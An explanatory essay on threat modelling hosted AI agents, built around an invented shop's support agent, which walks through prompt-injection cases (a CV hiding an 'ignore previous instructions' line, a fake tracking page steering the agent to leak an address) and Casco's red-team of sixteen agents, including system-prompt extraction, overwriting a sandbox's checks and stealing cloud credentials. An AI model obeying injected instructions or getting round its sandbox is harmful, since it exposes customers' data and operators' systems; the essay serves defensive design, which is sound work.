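# Threat models for hosted AI agents that users can talk to directly

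## What a hosted agent is made of and how users reach it

A hosted agent is a language model with tools that runs on its operator's servers and that people use by talking to it. The operator is the organisation that deploys the agent and is responsible for it. Customer-support chats are a familiar example, and some can now look up an order or issue a refund as well as explain the returns policy.

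At the centre of the agent is a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The model writes a reply by predicting one token after another, and on its own it can only produce text. A tool is an ordinary function, such as a database lookup, that the software around the model runs when the model outputs a request for it.

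Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) distinguishes agents from chatbots by the loop they work in. An agent chooses a step, takes it, checks the result and revises its plan, and repeats this until it finishes or has to ask a person. A support agent may go through the loop only once or twice before it answers. What the tools can do matters more for security than how many times the agent repeats the loop, since one call to a refund function can move money.

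A hosted agent accepts any sentence a user types, and its next action depends on that sentence. A web form, by contrast, has only a few fields, and the site's programmers decide in advance what each may hold.

### The parts, in an invented shop

Take an online shop with 40,000 customers and a support agent on its website. The shop is invented, as are all its details. Its agent has five tools:

- `get_order` returns the contents, address and status of an order, given its number.
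- `issue_refund` pays money back, up to $200 without staff approval.
- `search_articles` searches the shop's help articles.
- `run_code` runs short programs that the model writes, for instance to add up a disputed bill.
- `fetch_page` downloads a web page, such as a courier's tracking page.

All five run on the shop's servers, but the shop rents the model from an AI company and sends it text over the internet.

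The context is all the text the model receives for one response. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions (for example, be polite and refund only damaged or missing goods). The conversation follows, along with any documents and tool results the agent has gathered. The context also includes descriptions of the tools. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, these go into the system message in a syntax the model learned in training.

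The harness is the ordinary code around the model that builds this context, runs the tool calls and returns the answers. Definitions of the term vary. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, counts everything except the model's reasoning as harness. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) is similar, defining it as the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools and has effects outside itself. Anthropic uses the word for the instructions and guardrails that the model operates under. Separating code from instructions is useful in a threat model because they fail differently. A $200 limit in the code of `issue_refund` applies whatever anyone types, while the same limit in the system prompt is just more text in the context, which the model will usually follow.

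An agent's memory is also text. A model keeps nothing from one response to the next, so the harness saves notes, such as a customer's preferred delivery address, and adds them to the context on the customer's next visit. The shop's agent has this kind of memory.

The last part is the credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that give their holder access to a system. The shop has one database key for its agent, which gives read access to every customer's orders.

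### From the chat window to the database and back

Suppose a customer signs in and writes that order 5512 has not arrived.

1. The customer's browser sends the sentence to the shop's server, with a cookie that shows which account has signed in.
2. On the shop's server, the harness assembles the context: system prompt, tool descriptions, saved notes about this customer, the conversation so far and the new sentence. It sends all of this to the AI company.
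3. On the AI company's servers, the model generates a response. Here the response is a tool call, a structured request naming `get_order` and giving 5512 as its argument. Nobody has touched the database yet.
4. Back on the shop's server, the harness runs `get_order`. The function connects to the database with the shop's key and requests order 5512. The database checks the key, finds it valid and returns the record.
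5. The harness adds the record to the context and sends the whole thing to the model again.
6. The model generates either another tool call, in which case steps 4 and 5 repeat, or a reply in plain words, which the harness passes to the browser.

OpenAI describes the same exchange in five steps, and its examples of tools include account lookups and refunds. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." In the shop, the operator wrote the code that executes the model's requests and can change it.

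A threat model has to note an exception for tools that AI companies run on their own servers. With Anthropic's web search, page fetching and code execution tools, the company's servers usually run the call and pass the result to the model before the operator's code receives anything. If the shop replaced its own `fetch_page` with a tool of this sort, its harness would normally have no record of which pages the agent downloaded until afterward.

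In step 4, the model supplies an order number that it took from the customer's message. If the customer had typed 5513, a stranger's order, the same six steps would have run in the same way, because none of them compares the order's owner with the signed-in account.

### What goes into a threat model

A threat model describes how a system could come to harm. It covers assets, attackers, entry points, trust boundaries and consequences, and is preferably written before an incident occurs.

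Assets are the things worth protecting, which at the shop are the order records, the refund money, the database key and the service itself. The attackers might include a customer who wants a refund for goods that arrived, or someone looking for a former partner's new address. Entry points are the places where outsiders' input gets in, including the chat box and every web page that `fetch_page` can download. A trust boundary separates parties or components that deserve different degrees of trust, so a check belongs there. Step 1 above crosses one between the browser and the shop's server. Step 4 crosses a less obvious one, between text that a model generated and code that acts on it. Consequences are the harm a successful attack would do. The shop could lose up to $200 to one false refund, and a stolen key could expose the purchase histories of 40,000 people.

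Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian agency wrote with counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends this exercise to anyone planning to deploy an agent, on the ground that an agent can significantly change the threats to the system it joins. For attackers there is a ready vocabulary from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, which sorts them by what they want and by what they control. They may want to disrupt the service, make it misperform, extract private information, or get round restrictions on its use. The two kinds of control that matter most for the shop are query access, meaning the ability to send messages to the model, and resource control, meaning the ability to alter documents or web pages that the model will later take in. Every customer has query access. Resource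 control belongs to anyone who can edit a page the agent might fetch. (NIST also lists control over training data and over the model itself, which a shop renting its model can do little about.)

*Security of AI Agents* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attackers are the agent's own users, that the server is secure and reachable only through the agent's interface, and that a user can defeat the model's safety training and prompt safeguards simply by interacting with it. It excludes software bugs such as memory errors in the tools. This threat model is narrow, but readers can see exactly what it leaves out. Its boldest assumption, that users can in effect control the agent, needs separate justification.

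What needs protecting depends on where the agent runs. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* compares a service that runs code in temporary containers on the company's servers with a programming agent that runs on the user's own computer. The programming agent puts the user's files and passwords at risk. With the server-side service, the engineers were protecting their own infrastructure, and protecting each tenant (a customer or organisation whose data must stay separate on a shared service) from the others. They call this the more traditional threat model. The shop's agent is also server-side.

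### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model act against its operator's or user's intent. In direct injection, the user types the text. For example, a customer might claim to be a shop manager testing the refund system and tell the agent to approve the next request without questions. In indirect injection, the text arrives in other content. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate who never talks to the system hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. An attacker could do the same to the shop's agent by putting instructions on a web page, if the agent had some reason to fetch it.

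Writers also use the term "prompt injection" differently. Some, including Anthropic, describe it only as instructions hidden in content that the agent processes. This leaves out instructions typed by the user, which would be a bad omission for a hosted agent open to the public.

The terms "direct" and "indirect" injection describe how the text reached the agent, which doesn't settle who is to blame. Anthropic reports an internal exercise in which a researcher sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into a coding agent. The prompt contained an instruction to send out the employee's credentials, so pasting it would be a direct injection by an innocent user. A shop customer could do the same with a phrase that a forum post promises will speed up refunds.

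### Authentication, authorisation and the confused deputy

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation decides whether that party may perform a given action on a given object. In the trace above, the cookie authenticated the customer to the shop, and the key authenticated the shop to the database. But no step checked whether the customer was authorised to access order 5512. The database checked only whether the shop was authorised, and the shop may read everything.

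The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn against checking permissions only when a system starts, because an attacker can then exploit an old "allow" decision. In their hypothetical example, which is similar to the shop, an agent handles support tickets and an attacker compromises a scheduling component from another supplier. The agent keeps relying on stored permissions for account functions that needed a fresh check on each request. Poor separation then lets the attacker move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

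Security engineers call a program that misuses its authority in this way a confused deputy. The program has more authority than its caller, and the caller induces it to use that authority on the caller's behalf. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had its licence, and the billing information was lost.

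Hardy points out that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the compiler got the licence. The compiler then had authority from both the user and the system, with no way to specify which it was using. Hardy's remedy was to have the user pass the compiler a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user without rights to the billing file would have no capability for that file to pass.

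The shop's `get_order` tool is in the same position as the compiler. It acts for a customer who may see only a few orders, but it uses a key that gives access to all of them. A customer can exploit this by simply typing 5513. Prompt injection makes the problem worse where the system prompt is the only obstacle, but the flaw is the authority the key gives the tool, and it would exist even with a perfectly obedient model.

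### Instructions and data in one stream

David C, a technical director at the UK National Cyber Security Centre, argues in the December 2025 essay with the CV example that prompt injection may never have a cure like the one for an older problem, SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. A careless website builds a query by pasting a visitor's input into the middle of a command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL into the name field can extend the command, perhaps to read or alter the whole database. The cure is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database engine never interprets that text as a command.

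The fix works because a database engine handles instructions and data differently, whereas a language model receives the system prompt, the customer's message and any fetched page as tokens in one sequence and predicts what comes next. Developers can make injection harder by training the model to favour the operator's instructions, marking untrusted passages, or trying to detect attacks. But David C argues that these measures all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't make one internally, and therefore proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can repair a deputy like Hardy's compiler, but with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood of confusion and limit the damage.

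NIST had described the flaw a few months earlier as similar to the one behind SQL injection. NIST and David C agree that the problem comes from instructions and data sharing a channel, but David C objects to the inference that a similar cure must exist. The claim is also hedged, because it is about current models and does not rule out separation elsewhere in the system. The Frontier Model Forum describes a design called CaMeL in which an interpreter outside the model tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces rules when an action is about to run.

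However, even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would leave much of the problem unsolved for a hosted agent, because customers are supposed to give it instructions. Whether the agent should carry out "Refund my order," for example, depends on whose order it is and what happened to the parcel, and the model cannot establish either from the wording.

Specialists rate prompt injection as a greater danger than recorded incidents suggest. OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation for software security, drew on hundreds of experts for its latest list of risks to language-model applications, and they ranked prompt injection first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that a ranking by incidents alone would have left it out of the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer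 clean attacks reach the public record. That is plausible, but the low count could also mean that the risk is smaller than the experts think. OWASP also advises teams to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach. This advice is easier to defend because it does not depend on how common attacks are.

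## Why to assume that the user controls the agent

The case for designing a hosted agent on He and colleagues' assumption, that users can in effect control it, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Users write part of the context.
2. The context can determine any tool call or answer.
3. No known training method or filter reliably stops users from exploiting this.
4. Therefore the system should stay secure even if a user chooses everything the model outputs.

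Designers can use the assumption that the user controls the agent as a rule. A designer who follows it asks what an attacker could do with each tool if a trick worked perfectly, even though nearly all of the shop's customers will use its agent honestly and many attempts to trick it will fail. David C equates the possible damage with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools.

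### How well the premises hold

Users write part of the context because the harness copies their messages into it. *"Disregard that!" attacks*, an essay on prompt injection, rejects two defenses against this. An operator could accept only structured input, with one field for the type of task and another for the question, but an attacker can still write free text in the question field. Or one model could read the customer's message and ask a second model to act, but the second model would then read text that the first one wrote under the attacker's influence. A menu of fixed choices would stop users from writing their own text into the context, but it would also remove most of the reason for using a language model.

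The context determines what the model does even when nobody is attacking, as when the model copies a customer's order number into a call to `get_order`. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves a stronger result about GPT-style transformers, the design behind most current language models. They are almost always surjective, which means that every possible output has some input that produces it. The exceptions are so rare among all possible parameter settings that training is exceedingly unlikely to produce one.

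The core of the argument is short. A typical layer takes a list of numbers *x*, rescales it to a standard size (written LN(*x*)), applies some function *f*, and adds the original back:

*g*(*x*) = *f*(LN(*x*)) + *x*

Suppose an attacker wants the output *y*. They need an input *x* for which *x* = *y* − *f*(LN(*x*)). Since LN(*x*) is bounded, *f*(LN(*x*)) can't be larger than some number *M*, so the right-hand side is always within distance *M* of *y*. It therefore maps the ball of radius *M* around *y* into itself. This map is continuous because real implementations add a small constant that prevents division by zero. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a map leaves at least one point unchanged, which is the input the attacker wants. The argument works for every *y*, so the layer is surjective, and so is a stack of such layers.

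The theorem is limited evidence about a chat box because it allows any list of numbers as input. A customer can send only tokens, each of which has one fixed list of numbers, and the operator's system prompt comes first. Jiang and Haghtalab also point out that an input may exist without anyone being able to find it with a feasible amount of computing. A simpler argument is more convincing for the shop. The outputs it should worry about are short, ordinary tool calls, such as a lookup of order 5513 or a $200 refund on order 5512. The agent has to be able to make both calls for the right customer, so training can't remove that ability.

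The premise about training and filters needs the most care. Researchers have repeatedly broken published defences, but that doesn't prove the next one will fail. Two recent papers argue that some failures are unavoidable.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, study models that turn trusted instructions and untrusted text into vectors (lists of numbers) in the same way. They imagine an observer who sees one such vector and must guess which kind of text it came from. If both kinds are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

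*P* = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the two sets of vectors differ, from 0 if they are distributed identically to 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, the best possible observer is still wrong 1% of the time. For the vectors that enter the model, some overlap is certain, because the word "refund" gets the same vector in the system prompt and in a customer's message. Vectors deeper in the model also reflect position and surrounding text, and there Pant and colleagues assume an overlap instead of proving one.

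The paper concludes that nothing inside such a model can guarantee that its decisions, including whether to authorise a tool call, depend only on what the untrusted text means and not on how someone encoded it. This does not establish how often the model will fail, and failures might be very rare. The guarantee would also be of limited use to the shop, since it would not protect against a customer who lies in plain English that a parcel never came. The paper's list of systems that the theorem does not cover is more useful to a designer. It includes systems in which a policy engine outside the model decides whether a tool call may run.

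*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) has a similar result for filters that screen prompts before the model reads them. The theorem relies on a standard kind of cryptographic puzzle that takes a known amount of work to solve. An attacker can lock a harmful request inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve but a much faster filter does not. The filter then can't reliably tell the prompt from a harmless one. The proof constructs a model that responds to such prompts, so it doesn't show that any particular commercial model would. An operator could also pay for a slower filter.

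So the theory supports a modest version of the premise, that nobody can currently guarantee that training or a filter will stop every attack. That is enough to justify assuming that the user controls a public agent, because attackers can try again. If a defence stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, a user who tries 100 times has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of getting through at least once.

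The conclusion also depends on how much work the alternative takes. A few lines of code in `get_order` can compare the order's owner with the signed-in account on every request, so leaving that judgement to the model would save the shop almost no work. No such check exists for whether a reply is rude, so the shop may reasonably rely on training for that and accept an occasional failure. The rule is strongest for actions and access to data, where ordinary code can decide.

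Assuming that the user controls the agent also covers the model's own mistakes. Goedecke notes in *Principles for coding securely with LLMs* that models sometimes get things badly wrong for no apparent reason, or do something reckless to reach a goal. A model that misreads 5512 as 5513 makes the same tool call as one that a customer has tricked into using 5513, so the same check stops both.

### The web rule it resembles

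Web developers have long made a similar assumption. A visitor's browser downloads and runs some of a website's code, and the visitor can read that code, change it, or ignore it and send their own requests to the server. If the shop's website had a refund form that disabled its button for amounts over $200, a visitor could re-enable the button in seconds, so the server has to check the amount.

MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the mistake of relying on a browser or other client program to protect the server. In its example, a server accepts one command to log in and another to change an address. The client sends the second command only after a successful login, but the server doesn't check that the user has logged in or that the name in the command is theirs. An attacker can therefore remove the login step from the client and change anyone's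 address. The shop made much the same mistake with order 5513.

MITRE recommends repeating every client-side check on the server. It still considers the client's checks useful, because they help honest users correct their input and can reveal attacks. If the server receives a value the client should have rejected, the client may have been tampered with. Instructions in a system prompt can reveal attacks in the same way. If the shop tells the model never to look up other people's orders, and `get_order` then receives a request for one, the model has either made a mistake or been manipulated, and the shop should record the request in both cases.

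*OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012) applies a similar rule to secrets. OAuth is a standard that lets an application use someone's account through a temporary credential, called a token, without learning their password. It distinguishes confidential clients, applications that can keep their own credentials secret, usually because they run on a secured server, from public clients, which can't. The standard example of a public client is code in a browser. For apps installed on a user's device, the standard tells developers to assume that someone can extract any client credential built into the app.

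Hardt also allows an application to combine both types, such as a confidential component on a server and a public one in the browser. This fits a hosted agent quite well, though the standard predates such agents. The harness can keep the shop's database key secret. The model should count as public, even though it also runs on a server, because anything in its context may end up in a reply to a stranger.

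*OAuth 2.0 for Browser-Based Applications*, a newer standard by Parecki, De Ryck and Waite, strongly recommends a design called Backend for Frontend for applications that handle personal data. A server component holds the tokens, and the browser gets only a cookie that identifies the session. The server component attaches the right token to each request from the browser and forwards the request only to approved destinations. An attacker who runs code in the page can't steal the tokens, but can still send requests through the server component, which can't distinguish them from the application's own. Parecki and colleagues call this client hijacking and rank it as less severe than a stolen token, because the attacker remains subject to the limits on the application.

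A well-built harness does the same job, with the same gap. A user who controls the model can't walk off with the database key, but can have the model request anything that the harness is willing to run. The parts correspond roughly as follows:

| Web application | Hosted agent |
| --- | --- |
| Code in the visitor's browser | The model and its context |
| A greyed-out button | A rule in the system prompt |
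| A password in the page's code | A password in the context |
| A request to the server | A tool call |
| The server's permission check | A permission check in the harness or the tool's code |

### Goedecke's and Eini's versions for agents

Goedecke recommends treating a model's output like user input. The operator should assume that anyone who contributes to the context has full control over the tools, so each tool needs the same access controls as a function that the website offers to the public. In his example, a tool that looks up a user's past messages should be `fetch_messages()`, with the surrounding code supplying the user's identity, and never `fetch_messages(user_id)`, which lets the model choose whose messages to fetch. The operator should be content for the user to call each tool with any input.

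Two of the shop's tools fail this test. `get_order` returns the record for any order number. `run_code` runs any program, and few shops would let website visitors run programs on their server. Goedecke makes an exception for code that runs in a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what the code can read, change or contact) if the operator is confident in the sandbox.

Oren Eini argues in *AI Agents Security* that an operator should treat the agent as an outsider with the same access as the user it represents, even though the operator built it. Eini compares the agent to a defence lawyer visiting a client in prison. The prison lets the lawyer in and cooperates up to a point, but doesn't assume that the lawyer is on its side. If a customer persuades the agent to look up a neighbour's orders, the server should return nothing, just as it should if the customer had edited the user number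 in a web address.

Many developers assume that the user does not control the agent. *How we hacked YC Spring 2025 batch's AI agents* (Brandel, 2025) reports that they give agents service-level permissions because the agents run on servers.

For most tools, the two versions lead to the same design. Eini's is more useful for deciding what the agent may read. He would let an agent see whether a product is in stock but not how many the shop has, because customers are not allowed to know the quantity. Similarly, if the shop's order records contain a staff note that a customer is suspected of false claims, `get_order` should remove the note before the record enters the context. Instructing the agent to keep the note private would not be enough, because the user could bypass the instruction.

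An agent with only the customer's access can still be useful. It can search several years of invoices for one purchase, which the customer could do but would find tedious. Eini lets the agent read such data directly but sends every change through the same business rules as the website. If a customer under 18 tries to buy alcohol, the code that adds items to the basket should reject the request, regardless of the model's output.

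Eini's claim that an agent built this way can do no damage that the user couldn't do alone is slightly too strong, because a user can abuse the agent itself. Goedecke warns that models are slow and need scarce hardware, so a fairly small number of simultaneous requests can tie up a service. The shop also pays its AI company for the model, so a customer who sends enormous messages all night could run up the bill without accessing anyone's data. Limits on message length and simultaneous sessions prevent much of this abuse.

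### Where a hosted agent differs from a browser

A visitor can read every line of code that the browser downloads, but getting information out of an agent by conversation is less certain. The model may refuse, leave parts out, or produce a plausible system prompt that differs from the real one, and the attacker may be unable to tell. Conversation also can't reveal information that the model has no access to, such as the shop's database key if it stays in the harness and no tool can read it.

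Persuading a model also gives a user less certain control than editing browser code does. Someone who edits the code can send exactly the request they want, while a model may call the wrong tool or refuse. Failed attempts give the operator some time and leave evidence, but permission checks are still necessary because an attacker has to succeed only once.

A hosted agent can expose the operator to more harm than a browser can, because it may run inside the operator's network, beside everyone's data. A browser normally holds one visitor's data on that visitor's own computer, so a visitor who makes it run a destructive program damages their own laptop. With `run_code`, the same program would run on the shop's server. The shop's `fetch_page` tool also sends its requests from the shop's servers, which may be able to reach internal systems that no customer's browser can. Developers who think of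 the agent as "just like a browser" may therefore underestimate the harm.

*"Disregard that!" attacks* illustrates the scale of the risk with a mobile phone company that gives its support agent tools for looking up customers, sending text messages and changing account balances. One customer tells the agent to text every customer that their contract is about to end unless they transfer £45 to a certain bank account. A user who edited the browser code could do this only if the company's server already let any visitor text every customer. The agent's tools allow it because the company built them for a trusted employee.

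The operator of a hosted agent has more control than a web developer has over a visitor's browser. The operator can record the whole conversation and every tool call that its harness runs. It can put deterministic checks, written in ordinary code, between the model and the tools. It can end a conversation, or switch off a tool such as `issue_refund` for everyone within a minute. A web developer can block requests when they reach the server, but can't stop a visitor from running an old or altered copy of the page.

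David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output. An attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal it early. Parecki and colleagues describe the server component in their design as the ideal place to look for unusual behaviour and limit the rate of requests. If the shop allowed an account ten refused lookups a day before suspending its access to the agent, the customer with a 1% chance per attempt would have about a 10% chance of success instead of 63%. The permission check is still necessary because an attempt may succeed before the account reaches the limit, and an attacker with many accounts can get around a per-account limit.

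### Agents that need more authority than their users

One objection is that a support agent with only the customer's access would be useless, because the shop built it to do things customers can't, such as issue refunds. *"Disregard that!" attacks* takes this view of customer service. It argues that a phone company's agent needs wide permissions to do its job, and therefore calls the security problem unsolved and probably insoluble.

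The objection confuses the authority to perform an action with the authority to ask for it. Online shops gave customers a "return this item" button long before they had agents. Pressing it can cause a payment from the shop's bank account, which the customer can't access. The shop's code has the authority to make that payment and uses it only under certain conditions. For the shop's agent, `issue_refund` could check that the order belongs to the signed-in customer, that the courier has recorded the parcel as lost, that nobody has already refunded it, and that the money will go back to the original card. A user who fully controls the model can then get exactly the refunds they are owed.

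The phone company could redesign its tools in the same way. If its text-message tool could send only to the signed-in customer's own number, the fraudster in the example could have sent the threatening message only to himself. The essay is right that no wording in the prompt would have stopped the attack, but its conclusion that the agent needs a tool for texting every customer doesn't follow.

Some decisions depend on judging what a customer says. Suppose a vase arrives cracked and the only evidence is the customer's description. Code can't check this claim, because no database can confirm the damage. The shop could have an employee approve each of these refunds. This works, but as the essay notes, it also means keeping the employees the agent was supposed to replace.

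Alternatively, the shop could accept some fraud and cap the losses. It might let the agent refund up to $50 on a customer's word, once a year per account, and up to $1,000 a day across the whole shop. The code has to enforce all three limits. Then, if a phrase that always gets a refund spreads on a forum, the shop loses at most $1,000 a day until someone notices. Shops already make similar decisions about human staff, who can also be deceived. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool where an operator can neither check nor cap the losses.

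### Honest users and hostile pages

Assuming that the user controls the agent protects the operator and its other customers from that user, but it does much less for an honest user whose agent reads something hostile. Commenters on Eini's essay raised this problem, and one imagined a helpful-looking prompt, shared online, with a hidden instruction to buy gift cards for its author. Anyone who pastes it in is allowed to buy gift cards, so the permission check passes. Eini answered by separating risks to the user from risks to the system. If a fraudster persuades a grandmother to send money, that is bad for her but not a security failure at her bank. It would be a much bigger problem if the fraudster could persuade the bank's teller.

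The distinction is useful for setting priorities, but an operator can't leave the first kind of risk to its customers, who didn't build the agent and can't see what it reads. Suppose a customer of the shop gets a text message with a parcel-tracking link and asks the agent whether the message is genuine. The agent opens the page with `fetch_page`. The page contains hidden instructions to look up the customer's latest order and then open another page on the same site, with the customer's home address written into the link. If the agent follows these instructions, it sends the address to the attacker. Every call is within the customer's rights, because the customer is allowed to see the order and to have the agent open web pages.

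Browsers solved a version of this problem with the same-origin policy. They run code from many websites on behalf of one person, and the policy stops a page from one site from reading or interacting with content from another. For example, an attacker's page open in one tab can't read a bank statement open in another.

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) tested this protection in seven browsers with built-in agents. The tests took place in January and February 2026 and used websites with pages from other sites embedded in them. In four of the browsers, the agent could read the embedded page even though the surrounding page could not. A malicious page that successfully injects instructions into such an agent can use it to carry data from one site to another, and the paper demonstrates such a theft on ChatGPT Atlas. In these cases, the same-origin policy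 protects the data only if the agent resists prompt injection. The study covers agents in users' own browsers, and the products may have changed since, but an agent on a server has the same weakness if it mixes a customer's private data with pages from strangers.

Keeping the agent away from bad pages is difficult. *AI Injection Attacks*, by a Microsoft browser security employee who writes as ericlaw, explains that lists of dangerous sites are always incomplete, and that popular, respectable sites contain comments and advertisements that anyone could have written. Isolating the agent from all personal data would make it safe but not very useful.

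It is better to start by assuming that everyone whose words are in the context controls the agent, not only the user. David C quotes a simple form of this from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose information it processes. Whoever wrote the tracking page has no right to see the customer's orders, so the agent should lose access to them once it has read the page.

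*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, suggests a similar rule that code can enforce. The system keeps a list of the sites whose content has entered the conversation. While the list is empty, the agent may send requests anywhere. With one site on the list, the agent may contact only that site, and with two or more it may contact none. If the shop adopted this rule and counted its own order records as a site, it would prevent the theft of the address. It would also block ordinary parcel tracking, because an agent that had read order 5512 could no longer open the courier's page.

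Google uses a more flexible version in Chrome, with one list of sites that the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. The component that chooses the sites on these lists doesn't see untrusted web content. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how Chrome decides which sites are relevant to a task. The shop's problem is easier because it knows which couriers it uses. If `fetch_page` could open only those couriers' websites, the agent couldn't read the fake tracking page or send an address to it.

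For actions that cost the user money, Goedecke recommends either having the user approve each one or making sure that nobody else can add to the context. The approval has to come through the harness, for instance through a button that shows the amount and the recipient, so that the model can't approve the action itself. This protects an honest customer from a hostile page, but a dishonest customer will just press the button, so the shop needs the permission check as well as the button.

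Agents for employees need both protections even more. One of Eini's readers pointed to bank representatives and personnel departments, who already have broad access. If the shop gave its support staff an agent with their level of access and had it read customers' emails, one hostile email could put all 40,000 customers' records at risk, even though the agent would have no more authority than its user.

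## Listing what the agent can reach and who might misuse it

Goedecke's rule is that the operator should be comfortable with the user calling each tool with any input. This only helps if the operator knows what the tools can do, so the work starts with a written list of everything the agent can read, change or contact.

### How to make the inventory

The inventory needs a row for each of these:

- every tool, including old ones that nobody removed after testing
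- every store that the agent or its tools can read or write, such as databases, files, saved notes and search indexes
- every network route, meaning any machine that the servers running the tools can connect to, even if no tool is supposed to
- every destination of output, meaning any place where text written by the model can end up

It is easy to overlook some of the destinations an agent can send data to. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* describes attackers hiding sensitive data in the arguments of a legitimate tool, such as one that sends emails or updates customer records. If the shop added a tool for leaving delivery notes, the notes would be a destination too, because a driver outside the shop reads them.

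For each row, the operator answers three questions:

1. Whose authority does it use? The credential decides this. `get_order`, for example, uses the shop's key even when a customer is asking.
2. Which arguments does the model supply? An argument that the harness fills in from the signed-in session doesn't count, because the model can't change it.
3. What is the worst result if the user chose all of those arguments?

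A tool's description is a poor guide to the worst harm it can do. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports two tests that IBM researchers carried out on commercial agents in 2025. One agent fixed bugs in code stored on GitHub, and its terminal tool accepted only commands from an approved list. The developers had left out `rm`, which deletes files, but had approved `sed`, which edits text. A little-known feature of `sed` runs other commands, so the testers could use it to run `rm` or anything else. An inventory that described `sed` as a text editor would have left out this ability.

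The other product was a platform for building agents. Its debugging page let users run their own tools with any arguments, without going through the model. That page needs its own row, and training the model could not make it safer.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that a tool's risk depends on what data it can access, what it can modify, and whether it can communicate with the outside. These abilities can be spread over several rows. For example, `get_order` reads a home address and `fetch_page` can send it to a stranger, so the operator should check every row that reads private data against every row that can send it somewhere.

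The next step is to rank the rows by harm and reach. Harm is how badly one person or company would suffer. Reach is how many people, or how much money, the problem could affect before someone stops it. Many risk rankings also include likelihood. This one leaves it out because it is hard to estimate for a new agent, and because assuming that the user controls the model means assuming the worst call will happen.

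The operator then removes, narrows or accepts each item, starting with the worst row. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* traces damaging actions by agents to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. Removing a tool reduces functionality, and narrowing it usually means reducing its permissions. Requiring a person's approval for certain calls reduces autonomy. For an accepted item, the inventory should record the largest loss the operator expects and who agreed to it.

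### Casco's test of sixteen agents

In a small exercise in mid-April 2025, Casco found several faults that an inventory could have caught. Casco, which sells security testing of AI agents and other software, attacked the agents of other companies in its spring 2025 batch at Y Combinator, an investor that funds start-ups in groups. Casco's chief executive, Rene Brandel, has said the aim was a splashy headline for the company's launch.

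Sixteen of the batch's agents were live. Brandel said in a talk that Casco set a thirty-minute timer for each agent and tried to extract its system prompt. Casco then looked for tools that accessed data or ran code, and tried to misuse them. It compromised seven of the sixteen agents. Brandel has described three cases in detail, each with a different fault.

*We hacked Y Combinator's AI agents* (Brandel, 2025) describes an agent with tools that looked up users and documents by identifier. Casco got the agent to reveal its system prompt and tool definitions by presenting it with an ethical dilemma. The agent's company had published a demonstration video that showed a user's identifier in the browser's address bar. Casco gave that identifier to the lookup tool and received the user's personal information, including an email address. The record also led to identifiers for chats and documents,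 which Casco could then look up.

The server had checked that the request came with a valid token, but not that the token's holder was allowed to see the record. This fault is called an insecure direct object reference. It occurs when a program returns the object matching an identifier without checking the caller's right to it. The shop's `get_order` has the same fault. Long, random identifiers would make guessing harder, but they wouldn't help once one appeared in a video, so the tool needs a permission check.

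Another company's agent ran code in a sandbox the company had built itself. The sandbox accepted only Python, blocked dangerous functions and restricted which files could run, but the agent could read and write files. Casco had the agent list the files, found the one that contained the security checks, and overwrote the checks with empty text. After that, Casco could run any code.

Brandel then explained in the talk how this gave Casco access to customer data. Cloud providers run a metadata service, which gives programs on a rented machine information about that machine, including a temporary credential for the account it runs under. Casco's code requested this credential and received one with broad permissions. The credential let Casco query the company's data warehouse, which held all of its customers' data. The company had made three mistakes: the sandbox could rewrite its own checks,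 code inside it could reach the metadata service, and the credential allowed far more than the agent needed. Fixing either of the last two would have protected the customer data even after the sandbox failed.

In the remaining case, the agent had a tool for creating databases. The tool downloaded a template from a private code repository, and the model supplied the repository's address. Casco supplied the address of its own server instead. The tool sent that server the company's repository credentials, which Casco then used to download the company's private code. This is server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send a request to an address its operator did not intend. Brandel's article on the case describes a different danger, that a malicious template could secretly copy new users' data to a table the attacker can read. Both attacks are possible because the user could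 choose the address.

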